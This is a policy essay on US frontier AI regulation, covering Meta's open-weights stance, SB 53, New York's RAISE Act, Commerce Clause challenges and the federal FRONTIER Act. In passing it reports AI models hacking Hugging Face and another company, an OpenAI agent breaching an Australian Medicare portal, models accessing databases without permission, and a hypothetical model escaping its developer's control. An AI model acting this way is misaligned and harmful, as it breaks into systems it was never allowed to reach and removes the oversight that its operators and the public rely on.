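Meta has been the best-known American advocate of open weights, but it has changed its position more than once. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. That month its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*).

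A year later Zuckerberg was much more enthusiastic about releasing open models. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on August 10, 2026, he wrote that restricting the open-source ecosystem would be a mistake and that Meta would resume releasing open models. Meta released the weights of one, Muse Glimmer, and promised a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that a Meta model had hacked another company only days earlier.

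In the essay, Zuckerberg takes no position on state disclosure laws. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared five developers in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* and described Meta as "quiet on transparency reporting". Zuckerberg does propose that labs give the government partly trained models while training continues, and that Meta's independent directors approve its safety criteria for releases. Government engineers could learn more from a partly trained model than from a written summary, but the public would learn nothing from this arrangement.

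One of his arguments supports mandatory disclosure more than he acknowledges. He writes that the most dangerous scenario would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. People outside a lab cannot check or balance such a model unless they know it exists.

### Regulating use instead of development

Accelerationists would rather punish harmful uses of AI than regulate how developers build it. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI to a hammer. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and legislators don't write separate rules for hammer-makers. He notes that legislators also chose not to regulate the internet's basic protocols and held websites and users responsible for breaking the law. Fraud and civil rights laws already apply to people who use AI, so he would spend money on training prosecutors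 instead of regulating development.

Laws against harmful use work well for fraud, but less well for the disasters that SB 53 covers, where a prosecution comes too late to help. They also assume a human culprit, and no customer had misused the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face. In such a case, the law would have to apply to the developer, and the authorities would have to find out what had happened.

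The hammer comparison also fits a licensing law better than a disclosure law. SB 53 lets developers build their models however they like, as long as they publish what they know about them.

Perault also calls the harms that legislators want developers to predict "speculative". This argument was stronger in early 2025 than it is now. Ziosi reports that some formerly hypothetical risks have now been documented, with models exploiting unknown software flaws and accessing outside databases without permission. There is less evidence on biological weapons. Zuckerberg stresses how few precedents there are and says that society should change its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge, which is sensible only if someone reports the early examples.

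Another objection concerns competition with China. Zuckerberg argues that competitors copy innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable, and that delaying American releases by a month could hand the lead to foreign labs. But SB 53 has no waiting period, and a developer may publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model. The objection applies more strongly to proposals such as Anthropic's for a federal agency that could block a release. The obstacles Zuckerberg identifies for American open models in particular are restrictions on training data and on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

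### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape regulation to their own advantage. On this theory, Anthropic supports safety rules because it can afford to comply with them and its smaller rivals can't.

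SB 53 would be an odd way to do that, since its heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors. McCandlish also expects the proposed 10^25 limit to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes the company trains more efficiently. This doesn't prove that Anthropic is disinterested, since it already publishes a safety framework and a law requiring one would cost it less than it would cost a large rival without one.

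But Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups and has its own interests. It also does not speak for all of Little Tech, since some start-ups and investors supported the RAISE Act, according to Transformer. The charge of regulatory capture would be more persuasive against a law that placed the same duties on companies with $10 million in revenue and companies with $10 billion.

### What the trade associations opposed

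Letters from three trade associations often come up in this debate, but only one is solely about SB 53, and none addresses the final act. The Chamber of Progress wrote to New York's governor about the RAISE Act and complained of the lack of "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today". At the time, the bill carried penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations.

In a letter of August 12, 2025, the Consumer Technology Association criticized five California bills. Its main complaint about SB 53 was the requirement for outside audits, which legislators later removed. It also objected to "measuring compute capability by cost", but the act as signed measures compute by the number of operations.

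The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members included OpenAI and Microsoft, made the most detailed case nine days later. It called the bill "extremely prescriptive" and warned that published safety protocols could become a roadmap for attackers. It also objected that developers would have to report a clerical error that briefly gave an employee access to a model's weights, even if the employee changed nothing. It argued that the state would then receive so many trivial reports that safety would not improve.

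That was a fair criticism, and the final act leaves out such harmless cases. But legislators also removed a more useful reporting requirement. The August draft would have required developers to report when a model first reached a dangerous-capability or catastrophic-risk threshold in their own safety protocols, so California would have learned of a dangerous new capability before anyone was hurt.

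### The record of voluntary disclosure

Perault would leave disclosure of anything beyond basic product facts voluntary. Bores counters that companies failed to live up to the voluntary White House commitments of 2023. He blames competition, which he says gives a company "extremely strong" reasons to take shortcuts when it has a profit target to meet or money to raise.

The incidents of 2026 give him another argument. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That is a long delay for a breach of government systems. California's SB 53 might not have helped, because it sets a high bar for incidents and Australia's prime minister described the direct effects as minor. The case supports a broader reporting duty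 than SB 53's.

Some critics think SB 53 is too weak to burden anybody much, and Newsom himself said that the law "does a little, not enough". ARI, an advocacy group, points out that a company could comply by stating in its published framework that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk. A company can also drop a promise by publishing a new policy without it. The act doesn't require a developer to reduce a serious danger it finds in a model already on sale.

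A law can be weak but still expensive if companies spend heavily on documents that nobody uses. But SB 53 lets each developer decide how much to promise, and therefore how much of the cost to take on.

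## The patchwork of state laws and the demand for a single federal rule

A developer trains a frontier model once and sells the same model in every state. If New York requires a document that California doesn't, the developer must either write it or stop selling in New York, which few companies would do. One legislature can therefore set a rule for the whole country. When several states pass different laws, the developer may also have to pay lawyers to reconcile their definitions and deadlines. Objectors call this a patchwork and want federal law to override state law, which is known as preemption.

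Thierer put the complaint to Congress in political terms in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*: "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". Supporters of disclosure can agree with that, as Anthropic does. The disagreement is mostly about what the federal rule should require and what states may do until it exists.

### How many state laws there are

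People who argue that state laws form a patchwork usually cite the number of bills. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), written for Andreessen Horowitz, reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. By March 2026, legislators in 45 states had introduced over 1,500 more.

Most bills never become law. According to Built In, a technology news site, 38 states adopted a little over 100 AI laws in the first half of 2025. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, counted 276 enacted bills. These totals are still large, but they cover AI laws of every kind. Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, for example, puts laws on AI in mental health and laws on frontier transparency in separate categories.

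Only three states have enacted frontier disclosure laws, so those laws make up about 1 percent of Hayden's total. The bill counts are poor evidence that frontier developers face conflicting disclosure duties, though they may show that a company selling AI products nationwide has many laws to review.

### Where the three frontier laws overlap

AEI notes that SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 share a core of safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* goes further and describes New York as having replicated California's law.

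California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE bill looked less alike in October 2025, when RAISE was awaiting the governor's decision. Downey and Sepe, of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, compared the two that month and found RAISE more aggressive on fines and oversight. They noted that SB 53 had whistleblower protections, and warned of "a medley of compliance burdens".

Amendments then removed much of the difference between New York's RAISE Act and California's law. When Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with up to $30 million in the earlier bill. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

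A developer could probably meet much of what these state laws require with one set of documents. It could write and publish a single safety framework covering every topic that any of the three states lists. Incident reports are harder to combine, because each state has its own recipient and New York's deadline is shorter. But a company that finishes its report within New York's 72 hours should also meet California's deadline, and can reuse most of the text.

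Disclosure laws do not usually conflict as product rules can. If one state required a safety feature that another banned, no single product could comply with both. But a developer that publishes more than California requires, to comply with another state's law, has not broken California's law.

The patchwork objection gets stronger as more states pass their own laws. Suppose 20 states each defined a reportable incident slightly differently. If a model escaped its developer's control, the company's lawyers would have a few days to check the incident against 20 definitions, and they would need answers from the engineers trying to contain the model. Each state could also penalize a late report. Three similar laws don't create this problem, but the risk of it is a good reason for Congress to act before there are 20.

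### The constitutional version of the argument

Objectors also argue that the Constitution already forbids some of these laws. It gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states, and courts have long inferred that states may not unduly burden that commerce even when Congress has done nothing. This doctrine is the dormant Commerce Clause. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, divide it into three parts:

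- A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses to help its own.
- A state may not regulate conduct that takes place wholly outside its borders.
- A state may not burden interstate commerce in a way that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits.

The first part hardly matters here, since few AI bills treat out-of-state companies worse. The second is unsettled. Some commentators think it is now only a factor in applying the third, but in 2025 a federal appeals court used it to block a Minnesota law that controlled drug prices in other states.

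The second part of the objection applies poorly to California, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. It applies better to New York and Illinois.

Courts call the third part the *Pike* test, after the 1970 Supreme Court case *Pike v. Bruce Church*. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court made it harder for a business to win under this test. It upheld California's ban on the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were outside the state. Farmers could change all their operations, set some aside for California, or stop selling there, and the cost of complying did not by itself make the law unconstitutional.

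The test survived, though, because six justices wanted to keep it and only three would have abolished it. Four of the six would have struck down the pork law, citing a price increase of 9.2 percent, possible harm to the pigs' health, and effects on farmers who didn't sell in California.

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI start-ups lack the pork farmers' options, because a small company can't easily build a separate product for one state or pass the costs on. An open-weight developer can't stop people in New York from downloading its model, even if it forbids them to use it there. They also suggest that risk assessments could make AI less safe by drawing engineers away from work on routine problems, much as the dissenters feared the pork law might hurt pigs.

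These arguments are better suited to laws that cover companies of every size. SB 53 exempts start-ups from its expensive duties and, as a disclosure law, doesn't require developers to make a separate product for California. A large developer would struggle to show that SB 53 imposes a heavier burden than California's pork law, which the Supreme Court upheld.

Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent. This supports their worry about start-ups, but the law is a single rule for the whole European Union, so the study can't show what a patchwork costs.

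In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault of Andreessen Horowitz concede that judges "almost never have the data" to weigh a state law's costs against its benefits. Nobody has settled how to compare economic fragmentation with better cybersecurity, or whether a law fails when its costs are two, three or four times its benefits.

They sensibly propose that legislators publish estimates of costs and benefits with each bill, and that companies report their compliance costs voluntarily or through an anonymous federal portal. The largest developers could already publish what SB 53 costs them, without waiting for a portal. Until someone produces such figures, a challenger will struggle to prove that the burden is clearly excessive.

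xAI is testing the doctrine in Colorado. In April 2026 it sued in federal court to overturn the state's AI Act, partly on dormant Commerce Clause grounds. That law concerns algorithmic discrimination, and Perault and Ramaswamy point out that it contains no provision limiting it to conduct or sales in Colorado. If xAI wins on that point, the ruling may say little about narrower laws such as SB 53.

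### From a moratorium to a federal standard

The first federal proposal, which Congress considered in 2025, was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. It would have blocked state disclosure duties without creating a federal one. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans tried again that November. That attempt also failed.

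President Trump then turned to the courts with a December 2025 executive order that told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and created a Justice Department task force to challenge them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges, and it faces the same shortage of evidence as any other challenger. In March 2026 the White House followed with a framework for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would preempt state rules. Hayden reports that the administration defended the framework by citing "woke" state laws, including the RAISE Act.

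Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published its own plan, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, in December 2025. It would let states punish harmful uses of AI but put Congress in charge of regulating how companies develop models. Developers of base models would have to disclose each model's developer, release date, intended uses, input and output types, languages, and terms of service, and the period its training data covers. Less powerful models would be exempt.

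Unlike Perault's proposed fact sheet, the list leaves out benchmark scores. The roadmap suggests that a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons and the ability to evade human control, but it doesn't say that developers must publish their own results or report incidents. If Congress enacted this disclosure list and displaced the state frontier laws, a product label would replace the safety frameworks and risk summaries that the public gets under those laws.

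Congress has since considered stronger duties. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft would have required large frontier developers to write and carry out risk plans before releasing new models and to report critical safety incidents to a federal center. In exchange, it would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this provision could preempt all three state frontier laws.

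Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the draft. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In July the two sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported.

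| Proposal | Disclosure required of developers | State laws displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | AI regulation in general, for ten years |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None by itself | None directly; the task force must win in court |
| a16z roadmap, December 2025 | Basic product facts | Rules on developing models |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Risk plans and incident reports | Rules on developing models, for three years |
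| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, audits and incident reports | Rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows much of SB 53's structure, including the threshold of 10^26 operations and the definition of catastrophic risk, with some changes. But it would require more of developers in most respects.

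| Provision | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Strength of the framework | Up to the developer | Must meet federal minimum requirements |
| Outside audits | None | Yearly |
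| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Stolen model weights or loss of control | Reportable if someone dies or is injured | Reportable in every case |
| Redacted passages | Developer keeps the originals | Developer also sends an unredacted copy to the Commerce Department |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, for each day it continues |

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company's safety measures were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. It would report at least every six months, and the company would have to publish a redacted copy of each report.

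The bill would fix several weaknesses of SB 53. A company could no longer comply by publishing a framework that promises almost nothing. The Hugging Face hack would probably have counted as a loss of control, as long as the models involved had used enough computing power. But the Business Software Alliance's complaint about trivial reports would apply again, since companies would have to report even harmless unauthorized access to model weights.

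One provision goes well beyond disclosure and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless renewed. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

Companies that opposed SB 1047 because it could block a release have reason to dislike this power, but they may value its limits. The developer could demand a hearing and challenge a final order in court, and no other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the same ground by any other route. A company that fears sudden, improvised intervention from Washington might prefer a strict procedure it can read in advance.

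### Which state laws the bill would displace

The preemption clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. California might argue that the clause doesn't cover duties already in force, because they are not "new."

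The bill would leave many other state rules in place. SB 53's whistleblower rules and AB 2013, California's training-data law, appear to fall outside the three areas, and Colorado's discrimination law would also seem to stand. The bill is therefore a poor answer to the patchwork Andreessen Horowitz describes, because it would free a handful of large companies from three similar laws and leave start-ups with most of the other state laws they have now.

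Supporters of the state laws often reply that preemption without an equal federal duty eliminates disclosure. This criticism is fair for the moratorium and the a16z roadmap. It is mostly wrong for the FRONTIER Act, which imposes stricter duties than the state laws but leaves three gaps.

The first problem is that states might be unable to enforce their laws for months before the federal replacements are running. The preemption clause has no delayed start, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting.

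A second gap concerns models below the computing threshold. The bill would require incident reports only for frontier models, but it would stop states from requiring them for any AI model. If a Claude model below the threshold escaped Anthropic's control, neither the federal government nor California could require a report under these rules. The Commerce Department couldn't fix this by lowering the threshold, because the bill only allows it to raise it.

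The last gap is that a company such as Safe Superintelligence could spend billions on training and still avoid the framework and audit requirements if it earned less than $50 million over three years. SB 53 has the same gap, but today another state could close it.

Congress could close all three gaps with modest amendments. It could keep state laws in force until the federal duties begin, preempt state incident-reporting rules only for models the federal rule covers, and count spending without requiring revenue. The sponsors have already shown that they don't want to shut states out completely, since their bill would let state attorneys general receive federal incident reports and sue developers that break the federal rules.

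### Congress has not acted

The simplest reply to the demand for a single federal rule is that no such rule exists. In a statement from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, cosponsor Scott Peters said the FRONTIER Act would provide uniform standards instead of a fifty-state patchwork. But LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a legislative tracker's page on the bill, lists its referral to two House committees on July 23 as the last action.

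Other AI bills have also moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That month, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until members passed AI safeguards, according to *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026). In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found members more willing to regulate than before but did not expect a quick result.

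If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats are set to control both chambers of the next Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill must also get past a president who wants light regulation and can veto it. He may reject a bill strict enough to satisfy the new majority.

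States can reduce duplication in the meantime. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer may then follow the federal rule instead. If New York and Illinois did the same, and all three states agreed on a common form and a 72-hour deadline, a developer could file one report without any state giving up its law.
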